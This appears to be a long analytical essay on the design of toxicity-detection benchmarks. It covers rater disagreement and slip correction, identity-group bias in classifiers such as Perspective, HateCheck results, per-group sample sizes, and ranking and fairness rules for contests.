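Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured how well a model agrees with individual raters on the data from Jigsaw's 2019 contest. They didn't want to penalise a model for raters' slips, so they first estimated how often raters give an answer they wouldn't usually give. The dataset has 100,696 cases in which a rater judged the same comment again. If p is the chance of a slip, a rater contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers is a slip, which happens with probability r:

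r = 2p(1 − p)

p = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2

When 55% to 60% of raters called a comment toxic, the chance that a rater would label it differently a second time was 0.291. This implies that about 17.6% of labels were slips, meaning they differed from the rater's own usual judgment. The correction removes these slips, so a comment labeled 60% toxic and 40% not toxic becomes 54% toxic and 28% not toxic, with the other 18% discarded. Gordon and colleagues then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and calculated AUC against the drawn labels.

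| Model | AUC, majority labels | AUC, individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network popular among Kaggle competitors | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Perfect copy of the majority labels | 1.000 | 0.734 |

(The paper's abstract gives a fall from 0.95 to 0.73. That puts the 0.95 that Jigsaw reported for its task beside the result for the perfect copy.)

The neural network scores 0.027 below perfect when tested against majority labels. When tested against individual raters' labels, it scores only 0.008 below a model that always predicts the majority label. Competitors who gain the last few thousandths are therefore getting closer to majority labels that many individual raters disagree with.

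The exact figures depend on the correction for slips. The perfect copy gets an AUC of 0.697 if every slip counts as an opinion, and 0.806 under another way of estimating slips. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, which gives a better idea of each rater's usual answer. The correction moved AUC only about a third of the way to the value based on those answers.

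A classifier can get a higher AUC than the perfect copy, although Gordon and colleagues describe the copy's results as the highest that any classifier could achieve. Their description is right for yes-or-no decisions, but AUC also depends on how a model ranks comments with the same yes-or-no label. Suppose ten raters judge three comments, and nine, four and none of them object. The perfect copy gives the last two comments the same score, and its AUC against the 30 individual ratings is 0.82. A model that scores each comment by the share of raters who object gets 0.91. Jigsaw's data include those shares, and some competitors trained on them, so disagreement limits a ranking less than 0.734 suggests.

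### Raters from the groups concerned

Disagreement among raters does more harm to a group if its members are usually the ones outvoted. To study this, researchers had three pools of raters re-rate comments from the Civil Comments dataset. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) analysed the ratings in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, using a measure of agreement that is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than by chance.

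Agreement on toxicity was low within every pool: 0.202 among African American raters, 0.240 in the control pool and 0.268 among LGBTQ raters. Between the African American and control pools it was 0.184. Dividing that by the level one would expect if the pools differed only as much as their own members do gives:

0.184 / √(0.202 × 0.240) ≈ 0.84

A value of 1 would mean that a rater's pool made no difference. The other two pairs of pools had values of 0.82 and 0.80. Identity therefore seems to matter, but most of the disagreement is between people in the same pool, so one African American rater can't represent the rest.

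The labels from Jigsaw's 2019 contest agreed less with each of the three rater pools than the pools did with one another. Agreement was 0.66 with the African American pool, 0.65 with the control pool and 0.57 with the LGBTQ pool. How Jigsaw recruited and instructed its original raters may therefore have mattered more than who they were.

Dutta and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the African American and LGBTQ pools both rated comments as more toxic than the control pool did. This suggests that some abuse goes unlabeled, whereas the dialect studies suggest that some harmless comments are labeled toxic. Raters from outside a group may be too harsh on how its members talk and too lenient on what others say about them.

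Changing whose ratings count can change decisions about toxicity. Gordon and colleagues developed "jury learning", a method that predicts how individual raters would vote and lets a moderator choose the mix of people on the jury. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of raters, and this changed 14% of the decisions.

### Groups and places missing from the list

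Raters also marked whether each comment mentioned an identity. Between four and ten people checked each comment, and Jigsaw published the share who saw a mention. Researchers then choose how large that share must be for a comment to count as part of the subgroup. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, counted an identity as mentioned if even one rater saw it. By that rule, 56% of the checked comments mention an identity, and 14.9% of those are toxic, compared with 6.8% of the rest. Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Centering the Margins*, used a cutoff of 0.5, so a comment in which two of five raters saw a reference to gay people would not count as mentioning them.

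No cutoff helps a group that isn't among the 24 identities. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Perspective scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. Perspective also missed local abuse, scoring a sentence at 0.10 with a common Hindi insult and at 0.97 with the insult's English equivalent.

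To find such words without a list, Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. They picked out words that were unusually common in tweets from one country that Perspective scored as toxic, then put each word into 33 template sentences to see how much it changed the score. Some words, such as "Muslim" and "feminist" in India, raised the score most in sentences that were moderately toxic without them. Others, including some local slurs, had little effect.

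The researchers then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group of words that included "Muslim" no more offensive than the group that barely affected Perspective's scores, which suggests that the higher scores were a mistake. Nigerian raters did find the corresponding group more offensive, so the method doesn't always separate bias from real abuse. The Indian raters may have been more middle-class and upper-caste than the country as a whole.

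In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Twitter researchers Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) studied a model that kept borderline abusive tweets from being recommended to people who didn't follow the author. They trained a simple second model to predict, from a tweet's words, whether the first had wrongly flagged it. They examined the 350 words, out of 6,313, that were most strongly linked to false alarms.

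Many of the terms were on Jigsaw's list, including "gay", "Muslim" and "black". Others were reclaimed slurs, country names such as Ethiopia and Palestine, and words like "racist" that people use to object to abuse. A benchmark limited to Jigsaw's identities would have revealed only some of these problems.

Yee and colleagues then added about 46,000 tweets, most of them harmless, containing a selection of these words to the training data. The difference in BPSN AUC between the best and worst keywords fell from 0.317 to 0.264. Results improved for some words and got worse for others, and the researchers couldn't work out why. Overall AUC went from 0.963 to 0.961, a change small enough to be noise.

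Unusual combinations of identities may each appear in too few comments for a reliable score. Raman and colleagues used a program to find the 5% of comments whose identity labels were least like the others. These comments mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and included more than half of the comments about Hindus, bisexual people and people with physical disabilities. Perspective's mean squared error on these unusual comments was 36% higher for toxicity and 70% higher for identity attacks.

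The method starts from Jigsaw's 24 labels, so it can find neglected combinations of those labels but not a group that has no label. The unusual comments were also much more abusive than the others, which could make them harder to score accurately whatever identities they mention. Comparing error rates between groups can't separate the effect of identity from that of everything else in the comments.

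### The same sentence with a different identity

Changing only the identity term in a sentence can show how that term affects the toxicity score. In one of Ghimire's examples, toxic-bert scored "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.90, but 0.68 when "Christian" replaced "Muslim".

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) did this systematically with four recent language models from Chinese developers. It used HateCheck, the test that had exposed both kinds of error in Perspective. HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates, each filled with the same seven groups. All four models had balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full test.

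On the full test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Wang and Song therefore calculated an "excess" error, a group's error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates:

| Model and group | Type of error | Excess, percentage points | 95% interval |
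|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, Black people | Harmless sentence flagged | 3.6 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| Hy4, women | Hate missed | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek, women | Hate missed | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| Hy4, immigrants | Hate missed | 2.9 | 1.0 to 5.1 |
| GLM, women | Hate missed | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |

GLM's false alarm gap for Black people shrank from at least 6.8 points to 3.6. Most other false alarm gaps also shrank towards zero, but the gaps in missed hate didn't.

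This is good evidence that some of the disparity in published results comes from which sentences a benchmark holds for each group. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of plain harmless sentences and 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, whichever group they concern. If reclaimed slurs make up a fifth of a benchmark's harmless sentences about Black people and none of those about Christians, the false positive rates are:

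Black people: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%

Christians: 2%

On a site where only 2% of harmless comments about Black people contain a reclaimed slur, the first rate would be about 2.8%.

The same could be true of real comments. In WILDS, differences in what the comments said may explain an unknown part of the gap in false alarms between comments about black people and comments about Christians. This is less of a problem when comparing models. DistilBERT and ALBERT scored the same comments, so the mix of comments can't by itself explain why one had a lower BPSN AUC than the other.

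Even when the mix of posts explains a gap between groups, people may still be harmed. If Black users write more posts with reclaimed slurs, a model that flags such posts will remove more of what they write. Wang and Song similarly describe these errors as over-policing of the way people talk within a group.

The false-alarm result also comes from only 96 harmless templates, so one sentence changes the rate by about a percentage point, and the interval for GLM is too wide to rule out a substantial gap. The result also doesn't show that older classifiers avoid such false alarms. Jigsaw's template tests also kept the wording constant, and Perspective's first model still scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" far too high.

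The evidence on missed hate is clearer. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its reasons differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed hate against women.

Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is clearly about a group. The comparison between "women like you" and "trans people like you" is less clear, because changing the identity may also change the meaning. The first may well be an insult to one person, while the second draws attention to a group.

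Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

### Higher scores from agreeing with biased raters

Swapped sentences help with an uneven mix of comments, but most published subgroup AUCs use real comments and the raters' own labels. If those labels are biased, a model can raise its Subgroup AUC by copying the bias. Here are four invented comments that mention Black people, with invented scores from two models:

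| Comment | Raters' label | Harmful? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open insult to Black people | Toxic | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur | Toxic | No | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A coded claim that Black people are criminals | Not toxic | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A remark about a Black mayor's budget | Not toxic | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Model A has a Subgroup AUC of 1.00 and model B has 0.75 when they are measured against the raters' labels. The two scores are swapped when the models are measured against actual harm.

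BPSN AUC would also be higher for model A. Raters called the greeting toxic, so it doesn't count as a harmless comment, and model A's false alarm on it doesn't lower its score. The coded claim counts as harmless, so flagging it lowers model B's score. The 2019 score, worst-group accuracy and false positive rates all depend on the same labels. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that their own study could find only false alarms that Twitter's raters recognised as false.

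Label errors can reverse a ranking when raters consistently mislabel comments that share a feature a model can learn, such as a dialect or a reclaimed word. Random errors would move every model's AUC towards 0.5, but the better model would usually stay ahead. Competitors train on labels that Jigsaw collected in the same way as the test labels, so a stronger model may also be better at learning the raters' consistent errors.

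## What would a better toxicity benchmark require?

A better toxicity benchmark would need many more comments about small groups than most test sets have, and a ranking that no model can top if it performs poorly on comments about one of those groups. It would also need someone to maintain it for years. The statistical methods are mostly old and inexpensive to run, and several audits and benchmarks from 2026 already use some of them. Labelling the comments and paying for maintenance are harder.

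### Shared places

The easiest improvement is to give models the same rank when a paired test shows no significant difference between them. Kaggle already receives the predictions needed to run this test.

Ties between models can overlap. Suppose a significance test can detect only score gaps larger than 0.0010, and models A, B and C score 0.9874, 0.9868 and 0.9862. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A is significantly better than C. The organiser can set each model's rank at one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it. A and B then share first place, and C ranks second.

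In the 2018 toxicity contest, fewer than 19 teams would have shared first place if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.90, compared with more than 1,000 if the errors were uncorrelated.

Outsiders can run paired tests when an organiser publishes the predictions, as Hu did in *Safety-Flag* (2026) for 13 moderation models. Marot and colleagues include a check of ranking stability in their template for the paper that organisers write after a contest, but organisers have usually announced the winners by then.

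A contest with prize money still needs one winner. The organiser could announce a tie-breaker in advance, such as comparing each model's false positive rate on the group where it does worst and choosing the model with the lowest rate. Teams near the top would then have a reason to improve their model's performance on that group instead of adding another model to an ensemble.

### How many comments each group needs

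Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about Christians and 8% of harmless comments about Muslims. The usual formula for the number of harmless comments needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

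n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,060

Smaller differences need far more data. Detecting 5% against 6% takes about 8,200 harmless comments per group.

Several of the studies discussed earlier fall well short of 1,060:

| Test set | Harmless comments |
|---|---|
| WILDS, women (largest group) | 14,179 |
| WILDS, other religions (smallest group) | 2,980 |
| Surana's test set, women (largest group) | Fewer than 566 |
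| Badhe and Tiwari's first test, all tracked groups together | 137 |
| Wang and Song, each group | 96 |

WILDS has enough because Koh and colleagues enlarged the test set and merged small identity groups, but it has too few toxic comments to compare missed abuse as precisely. If a model misses 25% of toxic comments about one group and 28% about another, detecting the difference takes about 3,400 toxic comments per group. The largest group in WILDS has 2,270. The "other religions" group has only 520, and a test comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about eight percentage points or more.

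A benchmark also needs more harmless comments per group when it compares many groups. Eight groups make 28 pairs, and some pair will probably look different by chance. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a multimodal moderation system, tests every pair and applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With 28 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on. At the strictest level, detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 8% takes about 2,100 harmless comments per group.

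Comparing two models on the same group takes fewer comments. Suppose one model flags 5% of the group's harmless comments, the other flags 8%, and both flag the same 4%. About 430 harmless comments would then be enough to detect the difference, because the test depends only on the comments where the models disagree.

Finding the comments takes a lot of labelling. An organiser drawing at random from Jigsaw's data would need between 60,000 and 243,000 comments to get 1,060 harmless ones about homosexuality. The range is wide because raters checked only some of the comments for identities. With four raters per comment, this one group would require at least 240,000 judgements, although the same judgements could also find mentions of other groups.

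A word list or a classifier could find likely mentions first and save most of that work. The organiser would also need to add a random sample of the remaining comments, because people often refer to a group without using any listed words.

For very small groups, even this may not be enough. Only 2,499 comments in Jigsaw's dataset mention transgender people, so a test set with 1,060 harmless ones would take more than two fifths of them. An organiser would have to either collect new comments or publish a wide interval and say that the result is inconclusive.

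### Errors by group at a stated threshold

A benchmark with enough comments can publish a table of error rates for each group beside the main score. Hu combined seven safety benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and reported both kinds of error. These are the five small open models in the main ranking:

| Model | Macro-F1 | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
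|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Gemma ranks first but flags nearly twice as many harmless items as Qwen. A site that removes comments automatically might prefer Qwen.

Error rates also let a site estimate what would happen on its own comments. About 77% of Gemma's flags on this balanced test are correct. If it made errors at the same rates on a site where 8% of comments are toxic, only 23% of its flags would be correct. (The rates would probably be lower on ordinary comments, because the test includes harmless prompts that people wrote to provoke false alarms.)

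Hu's main ranking has no columns for identity groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of training-data filters and chatbot guardrails, does report the share of sentences each system flags for each identity, with a 95% interval. But a flag rate combines correct flags with false alarms, so a toxicity benchmark should report separate rates of false positives and missed abuse for each identity, also with 95% intervals.

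The intervals matter because a percentage from a small group can look more precise than it is. Five false alarms on 96 harmless comments give a rate of 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 11.6%. With 53 false alarms on 1,060 comments, the rate is 5.0% and the interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%.

Models that produce scores also need thresholds. Using the same threshold for every model, such as 0.8, would be a poor choice because 0.8 from one model may correspond to 0.6 from another. The organiser could instead use a separate set of comments to find two thresholds for each model, one that flags 1% of all harmless comments and one that flags 5%. The table would then show each group's error rates at both thresholds.

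A benchmark should report both missed toxic content and harmless content wrongly flagged, even if it is mainly meant to measure one of them. *SoftHateBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise hostility in polite or indirect language, scores them by the share of hateful items they catch. On that measure alone, a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

### Three ranking rules and three winners

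A table doesn't determine which model comes first. Here are three invented models, with BPSN AUC as the measure of false alarms about each group:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.968 |
| BPSN AUC, women | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| BPSN AUC, Muslims | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| BPSN AUC, gay people | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Weighted sum: half overall AUC, half group average | 0.949 | 0.930 | 0.936 |
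| Lowest group | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| At least 0.88 for every group | No | Yes | Yes |

Model A has the highest weighted sum, although it does much worse than the others on comments about gay people. Changing the balance between overall AUC and the group average would still leave A first, because it leads on both. Even the power mean from Jigsaw's 2019 contest, which penalises low values, puts A ahead of B, 0.911 to 0.910.

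Model B wins if the ranking uses only the worst group, because it scores 0.02 higher than model C on comments about gay people. That ranking doesn't count model B's overall AUC, which is 0.018 lower than model C's.

Which group scores worst also depends partly on chance. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about each of eight groups in the long run. If the test set has 100 harmless comments per group, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be about six percentage points apart. With 1,060 per group, the gap shrinks to about two points.

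Model C wins if every group has to reach 0.88 and the qualifying models then compete on overall AUC. This rule suits toxicity detection best because a good result for women can't make up for a bad one for gay people, and teams still have a reason to improve detection in general.

The choice of minimum can change the winner, though. At 0.84 model A would qualify and win, while at 0.90 only model B would qualify. The organiser should therefore set the minimum before seeing any entries and justify it by what users and moderators can tolerate. Teams also gain nothing by raising a group's score beyond the minimum, so the organiser would need to increase it over time.

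A minimum standard should also require evidence that a model meets it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test that assumes each group's disparity is within a preset tolerance and flags the groups where the data contradict this. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but in a contest it would favour models tested on very few comments, because small samples rarely provide enough evidence to reject the assumption.

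A safer rule is to pass a model only if its whole interval is within the limit. With a maximum false positive rate of 10%, the model with 53 false alarms on 1,060 comments would pass, but the model with five false alarms on 96 comments would not, although their rates are almost the same. Failing a model because the organiser supplied too few comments would be unfair to its developer, which is another reason to collect enough first.

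### How much the weights matter

The weights in a combined score can change the winner. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) recalculated the final ranking of a 2025 contest for AI agents that handle industrial maintenance, using 80 combinations of weights and scaling. The official winner came first in only 44% of them.

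The final score gave planning 40% of the weight and carrying out the plan 60%:

| Team | Planning | Execution | Official score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 | 56.923 |
| WaterLevel | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 | 57.321 |

Smart Maintenance Crew beats WaterLevel only if execution counts for more than about 56%. The organisers gave execution more weight because they considered it harder and closer to real use. That is a reasonable argument for a higher weight, but not for choosing 60% over 55%.

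One component of the score was also mistakenly scaled from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect instead of counting for the intended 10%. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place, and also third and fourth. Third and fourth were only 0.001 points apart.

The 44% figure depends on which alternatives the researchers tried, and some were extreme. They varied the weight on execution from 0% to 100%, and few organisers would ignore half of their own contest. But even a modest change, from 60% to 50%, produces a different winner.

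Patel and colleagues recommend putting all components on a common scale or publishing the ranking under a range of weights. Both take little work. For the 2019 toxicity contest, Kaggle could have shown whether the same team would still have won if false alarms had counted twice as much as missed abuse.

### HateCheck and tests for known mistakes

Error rates by group can still miss a fault that affects all groups equally. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 3,728 short test cases in *HateCheck* to look for specific mistakes. The cases are grouped into 29 tests, which they chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats or deliberate misspellings. The other 11 use similar words harmlessly, for example to object to someone else's abuse.

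When they tested Perspective in December 2020, its accuracy on sentences that differed only in the group they named was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups. A table by group would have made the model look even-handed. The individual tests gave a very different picture:

| Type of comment | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 100.0% |
| Neutral statements that mention a group | 84.1% |
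| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% |
| Quoting hate speech to condemn it | 15.6% |
| Harmless negations, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 3.8% |

Another model in the same study had the opposite problem. It classified only 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. A benchmark needs both kinds of breakdown to catch both problems.

Newer models do much better on HateCheck overall. Perspective's balanced accuracy was about 0.69, compared with more than 0.95 for all four language models that Wang and Song tested. The overall score no longer separates good models well, and the differences between groups are now more informative.

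Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about the definition of hate speech. Wang and Song found that all four models failed on the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Many of the sentences that all four got wrong insult an individual, and the models used a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does. A benchmark should therefore publish its definition and give it to any model that can follow instructions.

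Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and they recommend using the test alongside real comments. The test also has to change for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. It therefore can't detect errors on reclaimed slurs, which are among Perspective's worst.

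For real comments, a benchmark should also publish each rater's answer, since a majority label hides disagreements between and within groups. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) found that people's toxicity ratings of identical content differ by gender, race and sexual orientation. It also simulated moderation teams with different members to estimate which groups' preferences their decisions would protect. With individual ratings, researchers can check whether a model still meets the minimum standard when they use only ratings from the group concerned.

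### What Perspective's closure teaches

A better toxicity benchmark would require a scoring tool that stays available, because nobody can repeat a measurement after the tool's owner withdraws it. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and won't directly help users move to another tool when the service closes on 31 December. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

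Perspective had caused problems for researchers long before the closure. Jigsaw retrained it without giving each version a number that papers could cite. When researchers rescored old results with a later version, the ranking of the 37 language models in a Stanford toxicity benchmark changed, although the models were the same. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention.

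Even the definition of toxicity was inconsistent. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let raters call a comment toxic if it was either one.

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor, half technical and half about how it is run, and several apply directly to a benchmark. Every result should come with the exact versions of the model, data and metric used. The organiser should publish the rating instructions, state what the benchmark doesn't measure, and work with the communities affected by toxicity to define it. The benchmark should also be independent of the systems it tests and have several funders, so that it can continue if one leaves.

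They conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. For instance, OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service's "latest" label.

Better precedents exist outside toxicity detection. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains a popular program for testing language models and gives each test a version number. Contributors raise the number whenever a change would affect the results and record what they changed. Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began at Meta, moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing.

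Version numbers also let maintainers correct faults, such as the one in MLE-bench's grading script for the 2019 contest, without mixing old and new results. A new version every year or so would also keep up with changes in language. Koh and colleagues note that most of the comments in WILDS come from a period of about a year, and those comments are now almost a decade old.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but the archive can't provide scores for new texts. The group also asked Jigsaw to release its models and rating instructions, which would let outsiders investigate why Perspective made its errors.

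Money is the main obstacle, since research grants usually end long before a benchmark does. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what their proposal would cost, but they suggest that three academic associations set up a permanent working group with its own funding.

### Would more numbers weaken the incentive?

A single number gives thousands of people the same clear goal, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, accept that leaderboards have been very successful at producing more accurate models. They object that leaderboards reward nothing else. Suppose a simple model is 81% accurate and the best one is 92% accurate. Many users would be happy with a small, fast model at 85%, but it would not reach the top of the leaderboard. The same is true of a model that treats groups more evenly.

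They suggest that leaderboards report speed, size and performance on the worst-off group, and let users choose how much weight to give each measure or filter out models that don't meet their requirements. Some leaderboards had already taken small steps. SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, included a test for gender bias, and another leaderboard listed each model's size without using it in the ranking.

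Adjustable weights are useful to a news site choosing a classifier, but they would be a weak incentive in a contest because a company could pick the weights that put its own model first and advertise the result. A minimum standard avoids this by keeping one official ranking and admitting only the models that meet the standard. The 2019 contest is some evidence that this would work, since teams worked on weighting identity comments once their score depended on it.

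### Gaming the group targets

Teams would also look for easy ways to pass. They could, for example, lower a model's toxicity score for every comment containing the word "gay". That might cut the false positive rate on those comments from 12% to 5% but raise the share of abuse missed among them from 25% to 45%. The benchmark therefore needs a limit on both error rates for every group.

A team could also train its model to handle the listed identities well and ignore all others. The organiser could discourage this by keeping some groups secret until the contest ends. The organiser would then publish those groups' names, the comments and the results, and choose different groups for the next version.

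Yee and colleagues found candidates at Twitter by picking out words that often appeared in false alarms. They calculated the three subgroup AUCs for each word, with intervals, and summarised how much the results varied between words after allowing for noise in small samples. A benchmark could run the same search on each year's entries.

### Sensitive labels

The keyword method also avoids collecting information about users. Yee and colleagues point out that companies struggle to get reliable demographic data, and that users may not want a company to record or guess their race or sexuality. Demographic categories can be crude or insulting to the people they describe.

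Labels for who a comment mentions are less sensitive than labels for who wrote it, because raters need to see only the text. But researchers can't use them to tell whether a model flags Black writers more often, and keywords help only if those writers use distinctive words. Benchmark developers could ask volunteers to contribute comments and describe themselves, and let only approved researchers see the personal details. That would cost more and exclude people who don't want to take part.

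Hartmann and colleagues want classifiers to consider who is speaking and what was said before, and they want benchmarks to publish information about raters. They acknowledge that these proposals increase risk, since both require more personal data about people who may already be targets of abuse.

### When fairness criteria conflict

No benchmark can require every kind of equality at once. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments and misses 25% of toxic ones, both for comments about gay people and for comments about women. In Jigsaw's data, 28% of comments about homosexuality are toxic, compared with 14% of those about women. Out of 1,000 comments about each group, the model would flag:

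| Comments about | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 210 | 36 | 15% |
| Women | 105 | 43 | 29% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag on a comment about women is twice as likely to be wrong. For flags to be equally likely to be wrong in both groups, at least one of the model's error rates would have to differ between them.

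Yee and colleagues note that different fairness measures reflect different values. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* keeps each group's error rates separate for a related reason, since combining them into one fairness score would hide the differences the audit was meant to find.

An organiser still has to choose which error measure to set a limit on. For a site that removes comments automatically, a limit on each group's false positive rate is easiest to defend, because it protects people who write harmless comments. A site where moderators check every flag might care more about how many of its flags are wrong, since wrong flags waste moderators' time. The benchmark can set its minimum standard on one measure and publish the other as well.
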